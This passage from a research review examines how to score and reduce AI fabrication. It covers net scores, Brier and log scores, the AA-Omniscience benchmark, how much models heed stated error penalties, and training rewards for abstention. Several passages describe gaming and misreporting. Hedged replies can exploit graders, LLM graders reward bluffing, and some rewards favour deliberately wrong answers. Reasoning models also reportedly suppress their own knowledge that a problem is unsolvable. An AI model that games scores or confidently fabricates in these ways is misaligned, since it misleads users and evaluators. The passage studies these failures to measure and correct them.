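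Accuracy is a good measure of knowledge if every model has to answer every question, as in the forced-answer pass described earlier, but not if some models abstain and others don't. A zero penalty for wrong answers can also suit the task. When Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that benchmarks AI models, introduced its own test of fabrication, it argued that a model should never make up facts but that attempts that might fail are useful in other work, such as coding. That is reasonable if automatic tests will reject a bad patch, but less reasonable if nobody checks the patch before using it.

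The *net score* is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. It is simple and takes one run, but it suits only operators for whom an error does as much harm as a right answer does good. Running the evaluation with several stated penalties for errors, such as 0, 1, 3 and 9, covers more uses and shows whether the model becomes stricter about when to answer as the penalty rises.

A *proper scoring rule* scores a model on its answer and its stated probability that the answer is right, and the model gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. The two best-known rules are the Brier score, the squared difference between confidence and outcome described earlier, and the *log score*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. The table shows the expected scores for different reported probabilities when an answer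 has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.25 | **0.21** | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Log score | 0.69 | **0.61** | 0.76 | infinite |
| Absolute difference | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.34 | **0.30** |

The last row is included as a warning. Scoring the plain difference between confidence and outcome isn't a proper rule, because the model does best by claiming certainty.

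The Brier and log scores differ most on confident errors. A wrong answer given at 90% confidence has a Brier score of 0.81, and one given at 99.9% has a score of 1.00. The log scores for the same answers are 2.3 and 6.9. An evaluator who cares about rare but serious errors might therefore prefer the log score. But a single wrong answer at 100% makes the average log score infinite, and models often report 100% confidence (Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 68% of its answers in Dai and Wang's experiment). Evaluators usually avoid this by treating 100% as 99% or 99.9%, but for a model like this, the choice between the two could easily decide the result.

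Both rules have a loophole. They reward an honest probability for whatever answer the model gives, but they don't reward giving a good answer. A model that answers "banana" to every question with 0% confidence gets a perfect score. Subtracting the Brier score from the ordinary accuracy point closes the loophole:

- a right answer at confidence q earns 1 − (1 − q)²
- a wrong answer at confidence q loses q²

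An answer reported at 70% confidence earns 0.91 points if it is right and loses 0.49 if it is wrong. Reporting 0% scores zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so it works like an abstention. A model that always reports 100% gets its net score, the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. Reporting the true probability p that an answer is right earns p² on average, so the model does best by choosing its most likely answer and reporting that probability.

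Suppose an operator gives the model's answer whenever its stated confidence exceeds t, and a right answer scores 1 − t while a wrong one scores −t. The average result over every threshold from 0% to 100% is exactly half the combined score. One run with confidence reports can therefore replace separate tests at every penalty. But half of the thresholds in that average are below 50%, and only a tenth are above 90%. Someone who needs a threshold of 95% should use the score at that threshold, calculated from the same reports, rather than the average.

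A proper scoring rule can't replace a test of abstention, because it scores the reported confidence, not the decision to answer or abstain. A model may still give an answer when its reported confidence is 20%. Kalai and colleagues point out that withholding such an answer is often better, particularly from users who disregard low-confidence warnings.

### How the ranking depends on the penalty

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test that Artificial Analysis built around the net score. Its first version had 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in law, health, business, software and other fields. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and dropped those that were ambiguous or too easy for current models. The models have no search tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better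 than being wrong. This only partly discloses the scoring rule, since "confident" could mean 50% or 95%.

Only three of the 36 models tested at launch scored above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100, with 36% of its answers right. Grok 4 and GPT-5 got more right (39%) but scored lower because they made more errors. These low scores reflect the difficulty of the questions as much as the quality of the models. The net score is zero when right and wrong answers are equally common, and harder questions push every model that guesses towards −100.

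The current version dates from October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it has 3,000 questions and leaves out both those that had become too easy and the 600 that the company had made public. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. With 3,000 questions, the margin of error on Fable 5.1's score is about 3 points, so second and third place are nearly tied.

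On accuracy, Fable 5.1 is first with 68%. Its net score of 46 then implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong. The published figures for Carbon imply about 59% right and 5% wrong. From these shares, anyone can calculate the score at other penalties:

| Error penalty L | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 57 | 46 | 2 | −130 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 56 | 54 | 45 | 17 |

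The two models switch rank near L = 0.5, a threshold of about 35%. Fable 5.1 is slightly better for someone who would accept two extra wrong answers to get one more right one, but Carbon is clearly better for someone who considers an error as bad as a right answer is good. At L = 9, Fable 5.1 does far worse than a model that always abstains.

These scores are for the models' answers to one prompt. If the prompt had stated a penalty of 9, Fable 5.1 might have abstained more and lost far fewer points. The scores also don't show whether Fable 5.1 is worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones or just more willing to answer. Finding out would require confidence reports or a forced-answer pass.

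A single penalty can also hide a change from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Fable 5, on the first version of the test. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, and wrong answers rose from about 22.0% to 23.8%. At L = 1 these changes cancel, so the net score stayed the same. At L = 3, the newer model would score 3.6 points lower.

### What a "hallucination rate" measures

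Artificial Analysis also publishes a *hallucination rate*, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. Carbon's rate is 11%, and Fable 5.1's works out at about 69%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but isn't among the top three on net score.

The hallucination rate is close to the false-alarm rate, but the two have different denominators. The false-alarm rate's includes only questions the model would get wrong if it had to answer, while the hallucination rate's also includes abstentions on questions it would have got right. Out of 1,000 questions, Carbon gave about 586 right answers, 46 wrong ones, and 368 abstentions or partial answers, so its hallucination rate is 46 out of 414, or 11%. If it could have got 100 of those 368 right, its false-alarm rate would be 46 out of 314, or 15%. The hallucination rate therefore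 usually underestimates the false-alarm rate, most of all for strict models that withhold many right answers. For GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, the hallucination rate is 25%, and the false-alarm rate, estimated using a run with forced guessing, is 27%.

Ratios like this cause problems in a combined score. The company's main ranking, the Intelligence Index, gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and the "non-hallucination rate" (100% minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%. When a model turns an abstention into a right answer, its accuracy rises, but so does its hallucination rate, because the denominator of that rate shrinks. With Fable 5.1's figures, the two effects almost cancel, so the model gains practically nothing in the Index from the extra right answer. With Carbon's figures, the same weights work like an error penalty of about 1.4. An author who wants a known penalty should add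 up points question by question and avoid ratios whose denominators depend on the model's answers.

### Penalties in human exams

Exams for people have used such rules for decades. OpenAI's preprint lists as examples India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams and, in the United States, the AMC mathematics contests and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE tests.

These penalties are usually much smaller than the ones proposed for language models, because they are meant to cancel the benefit of blind guessing, not to represent the harm done by a wrong answer. The SAT used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. Someone guessing blindly gains one point a fifth of the time and loses a quarter of a point otherwise, which averages zero. The threshold is 20%, so a student who can rule out even one option should guess.

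However, some students break that rule by skipping questions on which guessing would raise their expected score, and how often they do so varies with their attitude to risk and with gender. In a 2014 experiment by the economist Katherine Baldiga, which used SAT practice questions, everyone answered every question when wrong answers carried no penalty. With a small penalty, women skipped more questions than men who knew the material equally well. Differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap, and people who skipped questions scored worse than others with the same knowledge. The penalty was meant to make scores a purer measure of knowledge, but it also made them depend on willingness to guess. The SAT dropped its penalty in 2016.

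This argument against penalties is weaker for language models than for students, because evaluators also want to know how readily a model answers. But a net score still mixes that readiness with knowledge, so anyone who reads it as a measure of knowledge will underrate a model that abstains too often, just as the old SAT underrated cautious students. Evaluators can avoid this by measuring knowledge separately, with a test that makes the model answer every question.

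### Objections to penalties and open rubrics

Users rarely say how serious an error would be. Kalai and colleagues concede that this makes closed rubrics more realistic, and that only a closed test could measure whether a model treats a made-up elevator limit as worse than a made-up acronym without being told. A model might also adjust to a stated penalty in a test but still fabricate in ordinary conversation. Open rubrics directly test how a model will behave for operators who put a threshold in their instructions. For a general chatbot, the evaluator should also include questions with no rubric, worded as users would word them, and score the answers with penalties suited to each kind of question.

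Any particular penalty is also somewhat arbitrary. OpenAI's preprint argues that this matters little if the question states the penalty, since one model may then be best at every threshold. But the best model can also change with the threshold. Suppose the model from the earlier tables, which would get 60% of questions right if it had to answer them all and has a d′ of 1.5, is compared with one that would get 70% right and has a d′ of 0.5. Even if both apply every stated threshold perfectly, the second scores higher at L = 0 (700 points to 600), and the first scores higher at L = 3 (about 233 to 77). Stating the penalty makes the test fair, but someone still has to decide which penalties matter.

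Averaging over several penalties doesn't avoid the decision either. If Fable 5.1 and Carbon gave the same answers at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, Carbon's average lead would be 47 points on the penalty scale and only 5 on the reward scale, because the penalty scale gives the results at L = 9 far more weight. It is better to publish the score at each penalty, along with the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

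Many answers don't fit into "right", "wrong" and "abstained". OpenAI's preprint calls this three-way split a "false trichotomy" but defends it as better than having no "I don't know" option. AA-Omniscience adds a fourth grade for answers that are accurate but not precise enough. One question asks for the heating value of a kind of coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, while "25" counts as partially correct and "28.0" as wrong. A partial answer scores zero, like an abstention, so a model that is unsure of the decimal can round the number without risking a penalty. That seems fair, since the user still learns something true.

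Longer answers are harder to score. The simplest rule would count a biography with thirty correct statements and one invented date as a single error, the same as a biography that was entirely invented. The evaluator could score each statement separately, but then a model can offset a fabrication by adding easy facts. Another approach is to give no credit to work that contains a serious fabrication. In Harvey LAB-AA, Artificial Analysis's version of a legal benchmark, a task that meets every other requirement still scores zero if it contains a material hallucination. This discourages a model from padding good work with invented citations, but it doesn't reward abstaining, because a task the model declines presumably scores zero as well.

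Developers can also game the scores. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth out of 36 at launch. The most cautious model actually attempted 42% of the questions. Reporting accuracy next to the net score is enough to expose this trick. A more likely trick is hedging, with replies such as "I'm not certain, but it was probably 1890". If the grader counts that reply as an abstention when the date is wrong and as an answer when it is right, the model is never penalized for a wrong guess. The instructions to the grader should say that any reply containing a specific answer counts as an answer.

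Many of these evaluations use language models as graders. Kalai and colleagues note that such graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as right, even in mathematics, which rewards bluffing whatever the official penalty is. Developers may also train on public questions, deliberately or not. Artificial Analysis compared the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions of the current version and found almost perfect agreement (a correlation of 0.991, with an average difference of 0.2 points), so there was no sign of such training when the version came out.

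### Who reports such scores

Fabrication used to be measured by separate benchmarks that few people looked at, and Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more of them won't help while the main rankings reward guessing. Some of the main rankings have begun to change. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes how version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index replaced three widely used tests with newer ones, including one on recalling facts without guessing. In the current version, however, a wrong answer on that test scores worse than an abstention only because of the non-hallucination rate, which has a 5% weight. The leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam lists calibration error next to accuracy. Calibration error is useful but, as explained earlier, doesn't measure fabrication.

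Anthropic reported a net score in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, and Kalai and colleagues took the term from there. OpenAI gave a hallucination rate when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found that the figure in the launch post changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours, while the figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the available model's performance.

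That month, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported hallucination rates of 51% and 92% for the same two models on AA-Omniscience. Both sources show a large improvement, and Artificial Analysis found that accuracy didn't fall. But the same model's rate is 2% in one source and 51% in the other. Artificial Analysis uses questions chosen to be difficult and leaves right answers out of the denominator, and each choice raises the rate.

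The choice of denominator can greatly change a hallucination rate. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini's wrong answers were 21% of all questions, 25% of the questions it didn't get right, and 57% of the questions it answered. For o4-mini, the corresponding figures are 77%, 97% and 79%. A developer could truthfully publish any of these as the hallucination rate, so a published rate is of little use without the underlying counts.

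## Whether stating a penalty changes what models do

An open rubric, or a threshold written into an operator's instructions, is useful only if the model acts on it. A model that follows the rule requires 50% confidence before answering when the penalty is L = 1, and 90% when it is L = 9. Several research groups have tested this by asking a model the same questions under different stated penalties. Some models clearly require more confidence when the penalty is higher, though usually by less than the penalty warrants, and others barely change.

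### Four frontier models on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first with no scoring rule and then with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, each expressed in the prompt as the equivalent credit for abstaining. They also tested a check in which the model answers twice and then judges whether the answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer, and if not, it abstains. The table shows net scores (L = 1).

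| Model | No rule stated | Penalty stated | Check, no rule stated | Check and penalty stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty raised GPT-5's net score from 0.05 to 0.18. For every 100 questions, the wrong answers GPT-5 avoided outnumbered the right answers it lost by about 13. The check raised the score more than stating the penalty did, and with the check in place, stating the penalty added only 0.02.

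When the prompt stated no rule, the check reduced wrong answers. The share of wrong answers can be calculated from the published scores by subtracting the net score from accuracy. Without the check, GPT-5 got 49% right and 44% wrong, and abstained on 7%. With the check, it got 42% right and 14% wrong, and abstained on 44%, so about four in five of the extra abstentions prevented a wrong answer. Wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% for Gemini, from 47% to 15% for Grok and from 30% to 20% for Claude. The second answer also gives the model new evidence, so the change isn't purely the result of a stricter criterion for answering.

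With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But without the check, all four scored worse at L = 3 and L = 9 than if they had always abstained. Even the check might not be strict enough at the highest penalty. With 42% right and 14% wrong, GPT-5 would score about zero at L = 3 and −0.84 at L = 9.

The largest shifts came when models were told that errors carried no penalty and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and Claude's right answers rose from 37% to 46%. These models can change their criterion for answering on request, but it is less clear how well they adjust it to the size of a penalty.

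### From confidence to abstention in four phases

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether a model's confidence controls its decision to abstain. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The models answered without reasoning first.

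In the first phase, the models had to answer every question. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option and adjusted it to match accuracy. They also asked each model separately to rate its confidence. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right.

The second phase added a fifth option, to abstain, and a prompt that included the sentence "It's better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on the other 56.6%. Its confidence in the first phase predicted which questions it would skip, with about ten times the effect of question difficulty or any other factor tested. A rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

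However, these abstentions removed errors only slightly better than chance. If GPT-4o had the same candidate answers in both phases, 40% of its abstentions withheld a wrong answer, compared with 36% if it had abstained at random (a d′ of about 0.26). Its token probabilities were much more informative, with an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of questions. If confidence in right and wrong answers followed normal distributions of equal width, answering only the 43% of questions with the highest confidence would have made about 94% of the answers right, but only 69% were. Some of the gap arises because GPT-4o's preferred option changed on 18% of questions, but its decisions to abstain also seem to have followed its confidence only loosely.

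The third phase used *activation steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's activations as it runs. The researchers took questions that Gemma had answered correctly in the second phase and used as the pattern the average difference between its activations when it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and when it only slightly preferred it. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of 500 other questions. Adding the pattern cut this to 7.0% at the strongest setting, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5%.

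This is causal evidence, because changing the activations changed the behavior. But it doesn't show that the pattern represents Gemma's confidence that its answer is right. The researchers built the pattern from the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so it may represent an inclination to answer. The same problem affects their estimate that a shift in confidence explains 67% of the effect. They measured this shift partly by the probability of the abstention option, and Gemma abstains whenever that option is the most probable. A pattern taken from the first phase would be a cleaner test, because that phase had no option to abstain. The researchers chose the second phase because steering patterns are usually taken from the setting where they will be used.

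Steering also changed how often Gemma answered much more than how well it chose which questions to answer. Its answers were right 53.7% of the time when it answered 93% of the questions, and 59.2% of the time when it answered 33.5% of them. In about half of the added abstentions, Gemma withheld a right answer.

In the fourth phase, the prompt stated a threshold between 0% and 100%. It told the model to estimate privately how likely its answer was to be right, and to ask an all-knowing model for help if the estimate fell below the threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and the stated threshold affected its decisions about as strongly as its own confidence did. The researchers' fitted model gives the threshold at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain:

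stated threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

At 80% confidence, this is about 46%, so GPT-4o was far too strict. At a stated threshold of 50%, it needed about 82% confidence to answer, and each further 10 points raised that requirement by only 5.6 points. The shift from answering to abstaining was also gradual, as the stated threshold had to rise by 62 points to take the chance of abstaining from 27% to 73%.

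DeepSeek's multiplier was 1.05, so its requirement moved almost exactly as far as the stated threshold. Qwen's was 1.49 and Gemma's was 0.66. But the results for these four models are probably too favourable. The researchers left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. The original threshold prompt had no clear effect on Gemma, so they tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%.

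### Warnings about one of two answers

A model can also shift its criterion when it can't abstain. In a second set of experiments, Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 the same three sentence tasks, but warned in some prompts that one of the two possible responses carried a high risk. A careful model should then need stronger evidence before giving that response.

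GPT-5 did this on every task. Its criterion, c, was below −0.6 when one response was risky and above 0.6 when the other was. On the sentiment task, where d′ was above 3, these values are optimal if wrongly giving the risky response is at least six times as bad as the opposite mistake and positive and negative sentences are equally common. Across all three models, 22 of 27 comparisons between prompts showed a clear shift in the right direction.

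The warnings described the risk in words, so there is no correct criterion against which to judge the size of these shifts. The warnings also sometimes changed sensitivity (d′). On the deleted-word task, GPT-5's d′ differed by 41% between the prompt without a warning and one of those with a warning.

### Penalties that models mostly ignore

In other experiments, models responded much less to stated penalties. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, tested six models from the GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 families on multiple-choice exams. The prompt stated the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, and told the model to score as high as possible. In an extreme version, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so the model should always refuse. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, the models refused only 6–42% of the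 time.

The models could handle the arithmetic. When the researchers replaced the exam question with a plain gamble on one of four boxes, under the same scoring, refusals rose to 93–99%. The models seem to struggle when they have to answer a question, estimate confidence and weigh the payoffs all at once. Listing these steps in a single prompt didn't reliably help, but putting each step in a separate prompt did. On GPQA with L = 8, where always refusing would have scored 0, the average score was −3.66 when the prompt didn't mention the scoring, −3.47 when it did, and −1.31 with separate prompts.

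Separate prompts can't correct the confidence estimates. They raised GPT-4o's score on GPQA from −3.21 to −0.05 at L = 8, but only from −1.41 to −1.12 at L = 4. This is probably because GPT-4o often stated a confidence between 80%, the threshold for L = 4, and 89%, the threshold for L = 8, so it would answer at L = 4 and refuse at L = 8.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) introduced RiskEval, a test with stated penalties of up to 100 points, in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* They gave it to ten models, using questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Both abstention rates and stated confidence stayed nearly flat as the penalty rose. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

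The negative scores on SimpleQA could reflect overconfidence or a failure to apply the threshold, and RiskEval also helps to separate the two. The researchers compared each model's decisions to answer or abstain with those its stated confidence called for, then calculated the score it would have earned by following that confidence. The table gives results for Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more, where the threshold is at least 91%. Scores are divided by 1 + L, and always abstaining scores 0.

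| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit stated confidence | Score from own decisions | Score if threshold applied to stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

The models have both faults. They answered many questions when their stated confidence was below the threshold, and applying the threshold for them recovered much of the loss. But all ten models would still have scored below zero, because they gave some wrong answers with very high confidence. Qwen3-Next, the most overconfident of the four models in the table, would still have had the lowest score of the four if it had followed its own confidence. These results come from only 128 questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

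*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found a similar pattern in 11 frontier models at stated penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

### The wording and the number

A rise in abstentions after a prompt states a penalty doesn't prove that the model is following the penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the effect of the number in the prompt from the effect of the surrounding words. The study tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues' experiment. The table shows average abstention rates on 500 trivia questions. The prompt stated a threshold of 75% except in the row marked otherwise.

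| Wording | Abstentions |
|---|---|
| Original rule plus a request for a short reply | 9% |
| Paraphrase B | 10% |
| Original rule | 20% |
| Rule stated as penalty points | 24% |
| Paraphrase A | 35% |
| Permission to abstain, no threshold | 55% |
| Original rule plus "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 91% |

Raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% had almost no effect on how often the models abstained. With the "I abstain" line, abstentions fell by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, they fell by 5.5 points, so the models answered slightly more often as the rule became stricter. When the prompt stated no rule, adding the line raised abstentions from 4% to 54%.

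An operator who tested only one threshold could easily mistake this for success. With the "I abstain" line, 81–84% of the models' answers were right, compared with 35–61% when they had to answer everything. But they answered only 7–9% of questions, even at a threshold of 50%. When Moon instead applied a 50% threshold to the models' recalibrated P(True) scores, 46% of the questions could be answered, and 71% of those answers were right.

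Individual decisions were inconsistent too. Under the original rule, some models declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a higher one, on up to 40% of a model's questions. A model that followed a threshold rule would never do this if its estimate of its chance of being right stayed the same.

The models might have failed because they lacked information about how likely their answers were to be right, so Moon supplied it. Each prompt included the model's own answer, the probability that the answer was correct, and a threshold, and the model had to give the answer or abstain. A model should give an answer that is 80% likely to be right at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04. The average rose to 0.18 when the prompt contained only the probabilities, with no question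 or answer. Wu and colleagues' models similarly did better with a plain gamble.

Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 on the version with their own answers. Yet with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstentions on ordinary questions by only about 3 points. Applying a threshold to a supplied probability is evidently easier than applying it to one the model has to estimate. An evaluator should therefore run the free-answer pass at several stated thresholds and check that coverage falls as the threshold rises. The evaluator could also count the questions the model declines at one threshold but answers at a higher one.

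### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What the prompt stated | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues | Credit for abstaining | More abstention in nearly every case, but too little at L = 3 and L = 9 |
| Kumaran and colleagues | A confidence threshold and the steps for applying it | Clear shift, after rewording the prompt for one model |
| Servajean and Servajean | A warning in words, with no option to abstain | Clear shift in 22 of 27 comparisons |
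| Wu and colleagues | Points for each outcome | Refused 6–42% of GPQA questions when they should have refused all |
| Wang and colleagues | Points for each outcome | Almost none |
| Mohamadi and colleagues | A penalty for errors and permission to abstain | Almost none |
| Moon | Credit for abstaining and a threshold | Almost none, or slightly in the wrong direction |

Prompt wording probably explains a good part of the difference. Kumaran and colleagues told the model to estimate its confidence and compare it with a stated threshold. RiskEval stated only the points, so the model had to work out the threshold itself, and its prompt also included "Provide your best answer", which encourages answering. But an explicit threshold isn't enough, since Moon's prompts contained one.

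How often a model abstains also depends on the task. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions with no stated penalty, but on Humanity's Last Exam it got more than half of the questions wrong even at penalties of 10 or more. One possible reason is that SimpleQA tests facts a model may not know, whereas a model can work towards an answer to an exam question and may then treat the result as settled. Developers may also have trained their models to decline obscure factual questions more often than exam questions, though none of these experiments tests that.

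Differences between models are harder to isolate, because few experiments shared the same questions and prompt. The closest comparison is between Moon's small models and the frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues, since both groups received nearly the same rule. The frontier models generally abstained more as the threshold rose. Moon tested four of the small models on a version of SimpleQA, and none abstained detectably more at a 90% threshold than at 75%.

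Reasoning doesn't seem to determine whether a model responds to a stated penalty. GPT-4o shifted its criterion without reasoning, and Mohamadi and colleagues found that reasoning models were no more responsive than others and sometimes less. In RiskEval, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 made decisions that fitted its stated confidence 12% of the time, compared with 18% for the ordinary version.

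### Comparison with people

People also tend to adjust too little. In Koriat and Goldsmith's experiment, described earlier, the students' average threshold was 23 points higher at the high penalty than at the low one. It should have been 41 points higher, so they made 56% of the adjustment needed. GPT-4o's required confidence also changed by 56% as much as the stated threshold.

The exact match is a coincidence, since the two experiments measured confidence differently. The students also had a harder task, because they had to work out the threshold from the penalty, while GPT-4o was told the threshold. The students were too strict at the low penalty and too lenient at the high one, whereas GPT-4o was too strict throughout.

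If a model under-adjusts predictably, an operator can correct for it by stating a different number. By the formula above, a prompt would have to state a threshold of about 37% to make GPT-4o require 75% confidence. The operator would need to find this number using test questions, and repeat the process after any change to the model or the prompt. This correction won't work for models whose abstentions hardly change with the stated number, such as most of those in RiskEval and Moon's study.

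## Training models to abstain and to report confidence

A prompt can state a penalty for wrong answers, but the model's behavior also depends on its training, where a wrong answer often scores no lower than "I don't know". Developers can set the criterion for abstaining more directly by changing the training reward. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts each training question several times, a program or a second model grades the attempts, and the training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely. Abstentions therefore become more or less common depending on how their reward compares with those of the other attempts.

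### Right-or-wrong rewards

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This reward can make abstention less likely, but never more likely. Suppose a model attempts a hard question eight times and produces one lucky guess, four wrong answers and three abstentions. The average reward is 1/8. The guess scores above that and the abstentions score below it, so training makes the guess more likely and the abstentions less likely. If none of the attempts is right, all eight earn 0 and nothing changes.

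Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how reinforcement finetuning affects abstention in four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 40,000 competition maths problems, instructing it to reply "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on questions that have no answer, such as maths problems with a missing number. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of one test set before training and 8% afterwards. In eight of the twelve combinations of model and test set, the trained model declined 1% or fewer.

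*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of questions, with more than 35,000 unanswerable ones from 20 datasets. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, abstained on such questions less often than the ordinary models they were built from, with an average drop of 24%. Both learned to reason by imitating another model's written reasoning, so their results don't show how training with rewards affects abstention. Tülu 3 is better evidence because its developers released a version from each stage of training. Its abstention mostly improved during the earlier stages and fell after the stage with right-or-wrong rewards.

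The drop seems to come largely from a more lenient criterion for answering. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often express doubt in their working and then give a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that these models register internally that a problem has no solution but don't report it. In *AbstentionBench*, a system prompt describing when to abstain also raised abstention without adding many unnecessary refusals, which would be hard to explain if the models couldn't distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions.

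### What each reward favours

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a 40% chance of being right. The table compares the average reward for giving that answer with the reward for the alternative. Where the reward includes a confidence report, the alternative is a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence.

| Reward | Best answer | Alternative | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 1, anything else 0 | 0.40 | 0 | The answer |
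| Right 1, abstention 0, wrong −1 | −0.20 | 0 | Abstaining |
| Correctness plus Brier term | 0.16 | 0 | The answer, at 40% confidence |
| Brier term alone | −0.24 | 0 | A deliberately wrong answer |
| Correctness plus log score | −0.27 | 0 | A deliberately wrong answer |
| Stated threshold of 25% (L = 1/3) | 0.20 | 0 | The answer |
| Stated threshold of 75% (L = 3) | −1.40 | 0 | Abstaining |

In the log-score row, an honest report of 40% brings an average penalty of 0.67 points, more than the 0.40 the answer gains on average for correctness. With this reward, a deliberately wrong answer scores higher whenever the best answer is less than about 65% likely to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prove that the Brier term doesn't have this problem, and neither does any other proper scoring rule whose penalties are bounded, if the correctness reward is large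 enough.

### Three-valued rewards

The simplest remedy is to make the reward for a wrong answer negative. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the net score. They trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, without documents to consult:

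| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| Three-valued reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

Compared with the untrained model, the model trained with the three-valued reward gave 28 percentage points fewer wrong answers and only 1.4 points fewer right ones. Wei and colleagues conclude that it got better at recognising which questions it can't answer. They didn't test it with abstention ruled out, but the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward answered every question, so its 42.8% accuracy can serve as an estimate of what the others would have got right. On that assumption, d′ rose from about 0.8 before training to 1.9 afterwards. If d′ had stayed at 0.8, a stricter criterion that cut wrong answers to 16% would have left only about 25% of questions answered correctly, compared with the 38.7%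 observed.

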